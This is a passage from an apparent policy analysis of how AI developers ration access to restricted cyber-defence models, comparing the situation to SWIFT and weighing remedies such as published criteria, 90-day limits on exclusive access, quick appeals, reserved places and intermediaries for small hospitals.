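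Using this power also gives other countries a reason to escape it. Fishman recounts that after the United States imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014, China built its own payment system, CIPS. It now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. China needed only a system it could expand quickly in a crisis, not a replacement for the dollar system. UMass' *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic* summarises a column in which Ethan Zuckerman similarly argues that the US government's quarrel with Anthropic and the limited release of Mythos 5 have led some countries to consider building their own AI on Chinese open-source code.

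Hardware may be a more lasting chokepoint than models. A country that downloads a model such as Kimi still needs chips to run it, and Fishman puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85 percent.

### What the remedies would change

The main proposals address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would change | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Applicants would know what to prepare and could challenge an inconsistent decision | Cheap, but adds no places and may still favour institutions with certificates and audits |
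| Time limits on exclusive access | More defenders would get the model before open-weight models catch up | Developers might have to admit more users before their safeguards are ready |
| Appeal | Someone new could correct a mistaken refusal or withdrawal | Takes staff time, and cannot create places or computing power |
| Reserved places for small operators | Small institutions would no longer compete directly with large ones | May displace software makers whose repairs protect more people |
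| Access through intermediaries | Small institutions would get repairs or advice without running the model | They would depend on the intermediary, and a break-in there could expose many clients |

Fair admission rules helped applicants to SWIFT but also made SWIFT more important. SWIFT had once refused to admit the French postal operator, La Poste, for not being a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission ruled that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to follow an open-access model. More institutions then joined and came to depend on SWIFT. Similarly, if every hospital gained a right to use Claude, hospitals would have more to lose from Anthropic's later decisions, unless they could also use other models.

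AISI's estimates suggest a rough time limit of 90 days. If open-weight models follow after four to seven months, defenders outside the programme need access well before the fourth month to get any head start, and a 90-day limit would leave them at least a month. After 90 days, the rule could require a developer to admit any defender who passes a published check, or explain publicly why that would be unsafe. It need not require release to the general public. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to open something like its lowest verification tier in early July instead of October, or justify the delay. A developer might respond by starting its programmes later, so the limit should probably run from the day the first outside company gets the model.

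Appeals would also have to be quick. An appeal that takes two months uses up a quarter to a half of the lead. A decision within two weeks would help most applicants more than a thorough hearing. Appeals would help most when a developer withdraws access that someone already relies on, as happened to some of OpenAI's users in August. The developer already has a record of those people's work and doesn't have to find new places for them.

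If Anthropic had reserved ten of its first fifty places in April for rural hospitals, ten software makers would have had to wait, and the hospitals would have had little code to scan. This drawback shrinks as places become less scarce. It shrinks further if the reserved places go to organisations that already serve small institutions and have staff who can use the model, such as the security firms that monitor rural water systems.

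Intermediaries are probably the best option for institutions without security staff, but a large intermediary can become a hub itself. A firm that protects 2,000 clinics can raise its prices or drop a clinic that has nowhere else to go. Clients would be safer if they could take their records to another firm, and if each firm could run models from several developers, including an open-weight model. Cost need not prevent this, since in AISI's July tests a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model made the least progress.

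Small institutions could also own the intermediary. SWIFT began this way in the 1970s, when a group of European and American banks built a cooperative because they worried about depending on a messaging system owned by the bank now called Citibank. Rural hospitals could similarly join together to hire a security team and buy access to models. They would still need a developer's approval to use a restricted model, but they could request it together.

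The Stimson Center would rather put money and attention into faster patching and sturdier systems than into controlling access. Defenders would then have less need for the restricted model. A hospital with good basic security, for example, has less to lose when a developer turns it away. But the work takes years, and it wouldn't help a software maker that has to find a subtle flaw before attackers do.
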